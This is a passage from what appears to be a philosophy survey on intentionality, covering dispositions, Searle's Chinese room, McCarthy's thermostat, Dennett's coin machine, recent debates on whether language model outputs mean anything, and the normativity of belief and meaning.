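Oderberg accepts that powers are directed but denies that they are intentional. He revives the medieval idea of a final cause, the end for which a thing acts, and explains it without reference to purposes or wishes. A power is restricted to a certain range of manifestations and indifferent to the circumstances within that range. Salt put in water dissolves and does not turn to gold, for example, but it dissolves whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. Oderberg calls this combination "specific indifference". It belongs to the salt itself and is not a relation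 between salt and water, so salt would be soluble even in a world without water.

Thoughts, like physical dispositions, have specific indifference, which Oderberg says is why Brentano's criteria seem to fit both. But thoughts also have abstraction. When Fred thinks about how birds fly, he leaves out how they reproduce, and he could have thought about their reproduction instead and still have been thinking about birds. Salt, by contrast, dissolves in water in only one way, when water molecules break the bonds between its ions, and it can't dissolve the way sugar does. Borrowing from Aquinas's Latin, Oderberg concludes that there is physical intentionality in a way, but not strictly speaking.

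One might object that he describes the two cases at different levels of detail, since he divides up the salt's behaviour until only one kind of process is left but counts all of Fred's thoughts about birds as one kind. He replies that even the most specific thought leaves something out. Someone who thinks that Marilyn Monroe was Norma Jeane Mortenson, for example, is ignoring nearly everything else about her. This is a real difference, because nothing in the dissolving of a salt crystal corresponds to ignoring a feature of the water.

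It is harder to say what would count as abstraction in a machine. A program that reads the wingspan column in a table of birds and skips the egg column also leaves something out, but few people would say it was thinking about birds under an aspect. Oderberg believes that no purely material account can explain abstraction, which would mean that a computer could not abstract. He leaves the argument with the materialist for another occasion.

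### The metal pretzel

Anders Nes (2008) raised the problem for Crane's two features of directed states, which are that the object may not exist and that it is presented under an aspect. Suppose a magnetic ball is disposed to attract a metal pretzel. It can have this disposition even if there are no metal pretzels. Suppose there are also no passions for shrimp-flavoured ice-cream. Then "metal pretzel" and "passion for shrimp-flavoured ice-cream" both apply to nothing, but the ball is not disposed to attract a passion for shrimp-flavoured ice-cream. So an ordinary magnet seems to have both of Crane's features.

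Crane (2008), in *Reply to Nes*, conceded that it would not be progress to exclude magnets merely because they are not mental, since that would make it trivial that only mental states are intentional. He replied, as he had to Chisholm's tests, that Nes's features belong to sentences, including sentences that are not about minds. But he also accepted that he should have started from representation. Thoughts represent things, and a representation can represent what isn't there and always represents its object in a particular way. Dispositions such as solubility and fragility do not represent the dissolving or breaking in which they are manifested.

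He added that a disposition's manifestations are among its effects, and that causes do not represent their effects. Some philosophers hope to explain representation in terms of causal relations, but on their theories an effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. This argument works well for salt but less well for a thermostat, because the room's temperature causes the thermostat's metal strip to bend, and the bend therefore carries information about the temperature.

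Voltolini (2020), in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional*, agrees with Crane that magnets are not intentional but thinks Crane's appeal to representation fails. Philosophers use "representational content" and "intentional content" interchangeably, so saying that thoughts represent and dispositions don't may only repeat that thoughts are intentional and dispositions aren't. If "representation" means a physical symbol in the brain, Crane has built one disputed theory of thought into the definition of intentionality.

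Voltolini prefers to keep Crane's two features and interpret them correctly. When Sean Connery thinks of the Loch Ness monster, he is thinking of a particular thing, Nessie, even though it does not exist. The ball, however, is not disposed to attract any particular non-existent pretzel. Aspects also distinguish mental states from physical dispositions. Oedipus craved Jocasta but not his mother because he took them to be two people, whereas a magnet does not take anything to be one thing or two.

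The difference is clear for Nessie, but it does not cover every mental state. Joe can want an apple without there being a particular apple, existent or not, that he wants. If the ball fails the test because no particular pretzel is involved, Joe's desire seems to fail it too. Voltolini could distinguish the two cases by falling back on his more basic idea that a state's object is whatever its subject takes the state to be about, since only Joe is a subject. But the definition would then depend on a subject again, and whether a chatbot is a subject is the point in dispute.

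### Whether a disposition can be wrong

A more promising difference is that beliefs can be mistaken. If Ana believes that it is raining, but the drops on her window come from a neighbour's hose, her belief is wrong. A salt crystal that stays whole in a glass of water, perhaps because the water is already saturated, has not made a mistake.

When we find that salt does not dissolve in saturated brine, we change our description of the salt. We now say that it dissolves in water that is not yet saturated, rather than in water without qualification. The new description fits everything the salt does, so there is no error to attribute to it. We don't revise our description of Ana's belief in the same way, by saying she believed all along that it was either raining or that someone was using a hose. She believed that it was raining, and her belief was false. A state can be in error only if something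 other than its actual behaviour determines what it is supposed to match. Some philosophers propose that the state's function determines this, and salt, unlike a heart, has no function.

The possibility of error is too strict a mark of everything mental. If Joe wants an apple and never gets one, his desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. On Crane's account, a pain isn't true or false either. Voltolini distinguishes being about something from having content that can be true or false, and error requires the second. The possibility of error therefore fits belief and perception best. But those are the states most often in dispute when people ask whether a chatbot believes what it writes, and being directed at an outcome is too common a feature to settle that dispute.

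### Thermostats and next words

A thermostat is disposed to switch on the heating when the room falls below, say, nineteen degrees. It has this disposition even if it hangs in a tropical house that never gets that cold. We can't describe the disposition without mentioning switching on the heating, and it isn't a disposition to do so on any particular evening. The three characterisations that fit salt therefore fit the thermostat too, and by those characterisations it is directed at switching on the heating.

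The same is true of a language model. It takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Given "The capital of Austria is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Vienna". It has this tendency even if nobody ever types those words. We identify the tendency by its output, without reference to any particular day or server. But an untrained network, with its internal settings chosen at random, has tendencies of the same kind, only towards gibberish. If these tendencies showed that the trained network had a mind, they would show that the untrained one had a mind too.

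The model's tendency is also directed at the wrong thing. It is directed at producing the word "Vienna", just as solubility is directed at dissolving, whereas a person's belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria is about the city. To argue that the model has that belief, we would have to connect its tendency with the city, and the theory of dispositions does not supply that connection.

A philosopher who accepts that salt is directed could also accept panpsychism and say that salt, thermostats and networks all have minds of some sort. Martin and Pfeifer mentioned this option as a warning. Panpsychism would also make the question of whether chatbots have minds less interesting, since a chatbot would have one for the same reason salt does, and we would still want to know whether it had beliefs.

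Place and Molnar instead deny that directedness is sufficient for a mind. On their view, the fact that a network is directed at outcomes doesn't show that it has a mind. But because the network does have directedness, sceptics about machine minds would have to name something else that it lacks.

The remaining option is to keep the link between intentionality and minds but require more than directedness. Crane adds representation, Voltolini adds what the subject takes its state to be about, and Oderberg adds abstraction for rational thought. Another possible requirement is that the state can be in error. We can look for error without first deciding whether a machine has a point of view, but we have to ask where the standard of correctness comes from. A thermostat beside a hot lamp may read twenty-five degrees in a room that is at eighteen. Its reading is wrong because the people who made and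 use the thermostat treat the needle's position as a statement about the room. A critic can likewise say that when a chatbot writes that the capital of Austria is Salzburg, the sentence is false because of what English speakers mean by it.

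## Original and derived intentionality: Searle's case against machines

Unlike a thermostat's reading, a person's belief that it is raining can be false even if nobody else has any use for the belief. John Searle built a theory of intentionality around this difference and argued that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program.

### What it takes for a state to succeed

Searle set out the theory in his 1983 book *Intentionality*. A belief has to match the world, as the detective's list in Anscombe's example has to match what the shopper buys. With a desire or an intention, the world has to come to match the state, as the shopping has to match the shopper's list. Searle calls this difference direction of fit.

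A state's conditions of satisfaction are what must be the case for it to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, a desire if it comes true, and an intention if the person carries it out. Joe's belief that he will eat an apple and his desire to eat one have the same condition of satisfaction, that he eats an apple, but opposite directions of fit. An intention must also cause the action. If Joe intends to raise his arm and a doctor lifts it for him first, the arm goes up but Joe has not carried out his intention.

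Searle's conditions of satisfaction give beliefs the right objects. If we treat Ana's belief that it is raining as a disposition, it seems to be directed at taking an umbrella. But its condition of satisfaction is that it is raining, which is what the belief is about. However, Searle thought it impossible to explain intentionality in non-mental terms, so his theory doesn't give us a way to find out whether a machine's states have conditions of satisfaction.

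Searle did not think that every mental state is intentional, since he denied that undirected anxiety is. For him, intentionality is therefore a test for belief and understanding rather than a mark of the mental. A machine without intentionality would understand nothing, but that lack alone would not show that it had no moods.

### Original, derived and as-if

Searle illustrated his three-way division in 1992 with sentences that Cappelen and Dever quote. If he says he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day, he reports a real desire to drink. The desire has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic", because it is about drinking without anyone having to interpret it. If he says his lawn is thirsty, he means only that the lawn is in a situation in which he would be thirsty. This as-if intentionality is just a figure of speech. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif"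 means that the speaker is very thirsty, but the same words could have meant something else, or nothing. Its intentionality is real but derived from the people who use French.

Most people would group a chatbot's sentences with the French sentence, and a remark such as "the chatbot is dying to help" with the lawn. The dispute is whether a chatbot has anything that belongs with the thirst. Searle's example slightly favors his own view, because thirst includes a conscious feeling, and by 1992 he held that only a being capable of consciousness could have original intentionality. Someone can accept the division without accepting this claim about consciousness.

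### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle aimed his best-known argument at programs like those of the Yale computer scientist Roger Schank, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers no. The answer isn't in the story, so the program relies on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

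Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to hand out Chinese symbols in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the symbols they send in as stories and questions, and the symbols he hands back as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories.

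We can set out the argument in numbered steps:

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whatever runs it understands Chinese.
2. The man, together with his rules and papers, runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. If the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the whole made up of the man, the rules and the papers.
5. So running this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
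6. The same reasoning works for any other program, even one that controls a robot with cameras and motors.
7. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the wider target of Searle's argument is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by the material that plays those roles.

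Defenders of the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, reject premise 4. They say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still understand no Chinese.

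This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. He agreed with Searle that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but thought Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions. Ordinary computers support his general point that what is true of a process may not be true of whatever carries it out. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console can crash while the laptop keeps working.

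So premise 4 is open to doubt, but it doesn't follow that the Chinese process understands anything. Searle pointed out that the only reason to think it does is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He said the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information. The stomach comparison is less convincing because a stomach, unlike the Chinese process, can't hold a conversation.

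Defenders of the robot reply, which came from Yale, reject premise 6 and propose putting the computer inside a robot that sees through a camera, walks and hammers nails. Searle observed that this already concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagined the room inside the robot, with himself in it. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

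But defenders of the robot reply can say that the symbol for hamburgers means hamburgers because the sight of hamburgers reliably produces it, even if the man learns nothing from the camera. The man's ignorance counts against this only if nothing else in the robot can understand, so Searle's answer again depends on something like premise 4.

Others suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal power to produce intentional states, just as a computer simulation of lactation produces no milk. A critic can answer that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a program that simulates someone adding two and two gets four. Searle's response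 is that the computer does not know that "4" means four. Whether simulating understanding produces understanding therefore depends on whether a machine's symbols can mean anything to it.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that other materials might produce thought too, and considered this an empirical question. He concluded that a program is not sufficient for understanding, but a computer that runs one might still have whatever else is needed. To rule this out, he has to claim that computers lack the relevant causal powers of brains. He never identified those powers, so we can't test a computer for them the way we could test an unfamiliar organism for photosynthesis.

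### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979) had proposed a much less demanding standard in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He considered it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the attribution expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Even thermostats, he wrote, can be said to have beliefs. He had no interest in a mark of the mental and preferred to consider each mental quality separately. If we defined the mind by most of the human mind's qualities, McCarthy (1983) explained, we would conclude that the machines of his day had no minds, and we would lose the help that everyday psychology can give us in understanding them.

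Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's recollection of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. In a 1983 draft, McCarthy wrote that the thermostat had no other beliefs and did not even know that it was a thermostat. In another draft from that year, he cited an electric blanket leaflet warning that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy thought the manufacturer had used "think" correctly.

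Searle took it as given that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. The study of the mind starts from such facts, he said, and any theory that denies them is false. On his account, beliefs have direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. If thermostats literally had beliefs, strong AI could not tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle also insisted that whether a thing has a mind must depend on the thing itself, because otherwise an observer could choose to count hurricanes as minds and people as mindless.

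McCarthy replied that he had not attributed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He said we should attribute beliefs only to systems where this is the best way to express what somebody knows. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to zero and one. We don't need numbers to deal with an empty collection or a single object, but a number system still has to include zero and one.

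This answers the charge that minds would be everywhere, but not the complaint about observers. A heating engineer can explain what the candle does without the word "thinking", and a child perhaps can't, so if usefulness is the test, the thermostat's beliefs depend on who is describing it. The test of legitimacy avoids this problem, but the thermostat does badly on it. If Ana believes that the room is too cold, she may put on a jumper, close a window or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. If the thermostat "believes" it, the heating comes on. (Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, develops a similar idea.)

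### A coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In a 1987 essay, he described a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett called Q, and the machine then releases a drink. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into Q, that is an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where its new owners want it to accept quarter-balboas, which it can't distinguish from quarters. Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa goes in and an error when a US quarter does. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but Q means something different because people use the machine for a different purpose.

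Searle could accept all of this, since Q has only derived intentionality. But Dennett then argued that we are in the same position as the machine. Suppose a man wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century, so he has himself frozen and builds a robot to look after his capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers that nobody can foresee, so he designs it to make its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot's aims would still derive from its builder's. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described human beings as survival machines for genes, shaped by natural selection to pass those genes on. Dennett concluded that if the robot's aims are derived, ours are too.

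Searle's best reply is that natural selection has no aims from which our thoughts could get their meaning. He saw Darwin's achievement as explaining living things without appealing to anyone's purposes. Q means a quarter because the owners want quarters, and a French sentence means what it does because of how French speakers use it. In each case, somebody's mental states supply the meaning. Genes have no desires, and although evolution can explain why we have brains that produce thoughts, causing a state to exist does not give it a meaning. And if all meaning came from somebody's mental states, those states would have to get their meaning from further mental states, and so on without end.

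Dennett can agree that the chain ends in a process without a mind, but he denies that anything inside us fixes the meaning of our states independently of our history and surroundings. If Ana also goes to Panama and takes a quarter-balboa for a US quarter, her belief is false, and it stays false even if her employer wants quarter-balboas. In this respect she differs from the drinks machine. But she can also read the inscription, ask where the coin comes from and correct herself. Dennett would say that these abilities explain the difference. If he is right, a machine that had them would differ from the drinks machine in the same way.

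Even if Searle is right about evolution, it does not follow that everything people make for a purpose has only derived intentionality. A couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, but the child's wishes are still the child's own. So someone who says that a chatbot's intentionality is merely derived has to show that the chatbot has none of its own, not just that people made it.

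### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

In Searle's story programmers write the rules, whereas a language model learns from text, but Searle meant his argument to cover every program. Some critics of language models still rely on his distinction between original and derived intentionality. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a model to a thermometer that displays 22°C, which he says can malfunction but can't be mistaken. He argues that language models also have only derived intentionality, because they learn statistical relations among words without access to what the words stand for.

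Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the models' sentences have even derived meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with the word "bat". Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying animal and announces that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is false, even though it would be true on her hearers' interpretation. If so, her intention settles what "bat" means. They argue that intentions also settle whom a pronoun refers to, and whether "quite tall", said of a boy, means tall for a five-year-old or for a human being. They then extend the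 argument to all words. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to the conventions of one of them. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English.

The intentions need not be explicit, because if they had to be, small children could not say anything. Sita has one concept for the bat that is an animal and another for the bat used in sport, and what she means depends on which concept leads her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. Software first breaks the text into tokens, which may be words or meaningless fragments, and then represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. Training adjusts the model only to predict tokens, so any implicit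 intentions it had would be intentions to predict tokens.

The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented a word such as "bank" by the same vector in every text, but that transformers, the networks behind current language models, adjust each word's vector according to the words around it. The vector for "bat" therefore differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The argument from training is also weak, because we cannot infer from the goal of training how the trained network achieves it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that its early training rewarded prediction.

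Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on English* would have the same internal settings and outputs as one trained on English, so nothing inside the model would determine which language it was using. Nothing inside the drinks machine determined whether Q meant a quarter or a quarter-balboa either, yet Q still meant one or the other. A model's words might likewise mean what they do in English because English speakers wrote the training text.

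Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a view of this kind. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed this theory of names, made the same point about someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. But Millière and Buckner report Koch's proposal that a model may not need this intention, because its design already ensures that it keeps using names as its training text does.

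If the outputs are meaningless, we also need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. But we would learn about bats from an ant's trail only by luck, whereas a chatbot's answers to questions about bats are usually true if we read them as English. The obvious explanation for this reliability is that the model has learnt from people who used the words with their English meanings.

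### Whether borrowed meaning brings belief with it

Cappelen and Dever respond to the charge that language models have merely derived intentionality by arguing that it would apply to us too. In their example, Alex believes that quarks come in three colours. She could think about quarks only after learning the word from other people, so the content of her belief comes from a public language. Her perceptual beliefs also get their content from outside her, because evolution selected her senses for representing certain things. If getting content from outside ruled out belief, Alex would have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the case for original intentionality is as strong for language models as it is for us.

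The point about evolution has less force against Searle, because he thinks meaning is derived only when somebody's mental states supply it. He also said that by "intrinsic" he just meant the real thing, as opposed to as-if intentionality and derived forms such as sentences and pictures. Cappelen and Dever rightly object that this doesn't explain why a model's states belong with sentences and pictures rather than with our beliefs. But the quark example shows only that a belief can have borrowed content, not that borrowed content is enough for belief. The sentence "Quarks come in three colours" in Alex's physics textbook also gets its content from a public language, and the textbook believes nothing. Alex, by contrast, takes the sentence to be true, reasons from it, and would give it up if she found good evidence against it. Cappelen and Dever instead base their positive case on the everyday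 observation that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions.

Grindrod separates the question of how mental states get their meaning from the question of how uses of words get theirs. He thinks that language models fail plausible tests for meaningful mental states, because predicting missing words concerns only the relations between words, not the world. He considers the later training on human feedback too marginal to change this. But someone who uses a word can rely on an existing language for its meaning.

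Grindrod illustrates this with Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers have direct dealings with the thing named and can add to what the community associates with the name. Consumers rely on information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. He reaches a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory, which holds that a word's meaning depends on its proper function, roughly the job for which speakers have kept reproducing it. An ant traces the shape of a word by accident, but a model produces a word partly because of the job that word has done for speakers.

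Evans himself required a speaker to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly because many signs have more than one meaning. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests, following Eliot Michaelson, that the later course of a conversation might settle which meaning a word had. Sita's case is a problem for this as a general rule, because the later conversation would favour the sports-equipment meaning. But it shows only that a speaker's intention matters when there is one. Suppose a computer at a railway station assembles the announcement "The next train to Vienna leaves from platform four" from separate recordings. No one intended to say that about this train. The announcement is still false if the train leaves from platform six, and passengers who miss it have grounds for complaint.

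A stationmaster who made the same announcement sincerely would have a false belief about the train, but few people would say this of the computer. On Grindrod's account, a chatbot that writes that the capital of Austria is Salzburg has likewise produced a false sentence, whether or not it believes anything. He intends this result, since he wants to show that the outputs can have meaning even if the model has no meaningful mental states. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, also thinks the outputs are meaningful, but adds that without original intentionality it may make no sense to say that a model understands or thinks. If the appeal to a public language succeeds, it refutes Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion but not Searle's.

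This appeal works less well for new words. Millière and Buckner describe a problem that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one of its parts. Nobody has used the name before, so the model can't have borrowed its meaning from a community. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit the model with an intention to name that part, if that best explains its behaviour. Searle would presumably say that the name means something only to the person reading it. But suppose the model draws a cat and calls its left ear a "blim". A reader who guesses that a blim is a tail will have trouble when the model's next sentence mentions another blim on the right side of the head. Searle could reply that the reader is still doing all the interpreting, with more text to go on. To settle this, we would have to know what makes one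 use of "blim" correct and another a mistake.

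## Whether belief and meaning are essentially subject to norms

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke asked what makes a use of "+" correct. Suppose Ana has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. If she means addition by "+", she should answer 125. But Kripke defined another operation, "quus", that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the sums Ana has done fit quus as well as they fit plus. What makes it true that she meant plus, and that 5 would be a mistake?

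Ana's disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 doesn't settle what she means by "+", because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Ana tends to forget to carry, she will say 115, and if "+" means whatever operation her answers fit, then 115 is correct for her and she can never get a sum wrong. Her dispositions also don't cover numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, though those numbers still have a sum. And even if Ana always said 125, we could infer from her disposition only what she will say, not what she should say. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, quotes Kripke's conclusion that the relation between meaning and use is "normative, not descriptive".

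Someone who explains meaning by dispositions can restrict the explanation to some of them, such as those Ana has when she is rested and careful. The 115 she gives at midnight then counts as a mistake. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kripke's sceptic can ask why this is the right way to derive meanings from dispositions, rather than one that derives quus from the same dispositions.

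Critics of Kripke, including Jerry Fodor and Anandi Hattiangadi, argue that explaining mistakes is different from explaining the "should". A theory might explain why 115 is the wrong answer without implying that Ana ought to avoid wrong answers. If these critics are right, the example shows that a theory of meaning has to allow for error, but not that meaning is normative.

### What normativism claims

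Nobody denies that there are norms for speaking and believing, such as not lying and checking one's facts. Normativism is the stronger view that such norms are part of what meaning or belief is. McHugh and Whiting's *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief* defines normativism about belief as the claim that being subject to norms is essential to belief.

The word "essentially" matters because norms can depend on things that are not themselves normative. Whether we ought to take a walk depends on the weather, but the weather isn't normative. Even a norm without exceptions would not show that the thing it applies to is essentially normative. McHugh and Whiting observe that if people always ought to promote pleasure, pleasure might still be just a feeling.

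Being subject to a norm does not require satisfying it, so a normativist can accept that people's beliefs are often false and their reasoning often bad.

Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, distinguishes four things that might be normative: speech acts, the meanings of words, attitudes and contents. There may be a rule against asserting what you don't know, but it would be a rule about asserting, not about what words mean. The other three are easy to confuse, since the word "rain", Ana's belief that it is raining and the content of that belief all concern rain.

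Normativists also disagree about whether norms or content come first. Some think that norms give words and thoughts their content, as the rules of chess make a piece of carved wood a bishop. Others claim only that whatever has content brings norms with it, as making a promise creates an obligation.

### Words

The simplest argument for normativism about words infers how speakers ought to use "green" from when it is correct to use it. Boghossian defended this argument in 1989, but by 2003 he thought normativism about words had "no plausibility whatever". Ana could mean addition by "+", know that the correct answer to a sum is 125, and decide to say 5. She would be lying, but she would still mean addition. If she ought to say 125, that is because she wants to be helpful or because lying is wrong.

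Hattiangadi, who also denies that chatbots' outputs have meaning, similarly argues that Ana has no obligation to call only green things green if neither she nor her listener cares whether she speaks the truth. Daniel Whiting replies that if she called something green that wasn't, she would still violate a semantic obligation, though not a serious one. This seems to assume what he needs to show, since his opponents agree that her statement would be false and deny only that saying something false breaks a rule.

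Baker tests whether "meaning" is normative with a thought experiment originally designed for moral words. On a planet called Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" for different things than we do. Many philosophers feel that we and they would still disagree about what is good, rather than just use the same word with different meanings. Baker finds that similar stories about the word "meaning" don't produce that reaction, which suggests that "meaning" is not normative in the way "good" is.

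A speaker can also use the wrong word while being right about the facts. Suppose Joe thinks "arcane" means ancient, and calls an ancient Roman coin arcane. Alan Millar argues that Joe has taken part in a practice with rules, and is therefore committed to using the word as the practice requires. An opponent can reply that if Joe regularly uses the word this way, it means ancient when he says it. On this view, if Joe ought to change his usage, that is because he wants people to understand him.

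Hannah Ginsborg looks for the norm in speakers' attitudes to their own words. On her account, a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed both to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. A parrot that says "red" meets only the first condition. Ana meets both, so when she carelessly says 115, she departs from what she would regard as appropriate. Alexander Miller objects that it is hard to see how anyone could regard a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning.

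Ginsborg's second condition would be hard to check in a machine. A developer can train a chatbot to grade its own answers, but a trainer can also teach a parrot to say "right!" after it says "red". We would still have to know whether the grading expressed an attitude or was only another trained response.

### Belief, and the content of belief

Boghossian thinks belief differs from assertion. Ana can choose to assert what she knows is false, but she ought to believe that it is raining only if it is, and this norm doesn't depend on her choices or desires. He considers the norm part of the concept of belief, so someone who says that Ana believes it is raining, but doesn't see that her belief would be incorrect if it weren't raining, doesn't understand what belief is.

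Even if belief is subject to norms, it doesn't follow that content is normative. If it were, we would expect every attitude with content to be subject to norms. In Boghossian's example, Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next president. If Gore loses, the desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Ebenezer might also entertain the thought without believing or wanting anything, and Boghossian says of such idle thoughts that "you can do what you want with them."

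Content might still be normative indirectly, if we could understand it only through its role in belief. Boghossian finds some support for this in the concept of desire, which seems to depend on the concept of belief, though not the reverse. It is hard to imagine a creature that has desires but no beliefs, while we can imagine one that has beliefs but no desires. To want the apple in front of it, for example, a creature must believe that an apple is there. Boghossian is unsure whether idly entertaining a thought depends on belief in the same way, so he leaves open whether content is normative. He concludes that belief is normative and that the meaning of words is not.

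The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty for his argument about desire. Developmental psychologists have found evidence that children acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief, which is surprising if they need the concept of belief to grasp the concept of desire.

### Whether truth is something we ought to aim at

Even the claim about belief faces the objection that "correct" may just mean "true". Fred Dretske and David Papineau both hold that truth is a descriptive matter. In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), Papineau compares truth to the speed of a car. A fast car is not in itself a better one, but someone who wants to go fast ought to tune the engine. Similarly, people ought to reason carefully if they want the truth or there is some moral reason for them to have it. On this view belief has many norms, but they all come from what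 people value.

Papineau supports this with the case of an elderly man who avoids any evidence about his chance of developing cancer because learning it would upset him. The man is not doing what he must to have true beliefs on this subject, but he does not want them. Papineau does not think he is obviously doing anything wrong. If a norm of truth were built into belief, the man would be breaking it.

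A normativist could answer that the elderly man does break the norm, but for a good reason, like a doctor who speeds to an emergency. People do criticise those who believe things against the evidence, and McHugh and Whiting suggest that this habit might show that a norm applies. But Papineau can explain the habit too, since people usually value truth and depend on one another for it. The case therefore doesn't refute normativism, but it shows that the ordinary practice of criticism is not enough to establish it.

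The norm of truth is also hard to state. "Believe a claim if and only if it is true" would require everyone to believe every truth, including how many people were in Parma at six this morning. Nobody can do that, and most philosophers accept that people are obliged to do only what they can. Boghossian therefore keeps just the weaker half, that one ought to believe a claim only if it is true.

Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that this is now too weak. Taken literally, it says only that nobody has a duty to believe a falsehood. That doesn't make believing one wrong, just as it isn't wrong to wear a hat when nobody has a duty to. Whiting proposes that one *may* believe a claim if and only if it is true. This forbids false beliefs and demands nothing impossible. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that a mere permission can't explain other norms of belief, such as those of evidence. If Ana sees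 rain pouring down outside, it seems that she should conclude that it is raining, not just that she may. McHugh and Whiting add, reasonably, that philosophers haven't agreed on how to formulate moral principles either, and few people conclude that there are none.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that the norm could not guide anyone. Suppose Ana wonders whether it is raining and consults the rule that she may believe it is raining only if it is. To apply the rule, she first has to make up her mind about whether it is raining. But then she already has a belief, so the rule cannot guide her in forming it. If her belief is false, she will misapply the rule and conclude that the belief is permitted.

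Boghossian compares the norm of truth to the advice to buy low and sell high. An investor can't follow that advice directly, since nobody knows in advance when a price will be at its lowest, but it explains why the investor studies company accounts. Similarly, the norm of truth may guide Ana through the norms of evidence, such as the rule to look out of the window before deciding. In another reply, McHugh and Whiting suggest that a norm can guide people who never consult it, provided they form beliefs as it requires because they have internalised it.

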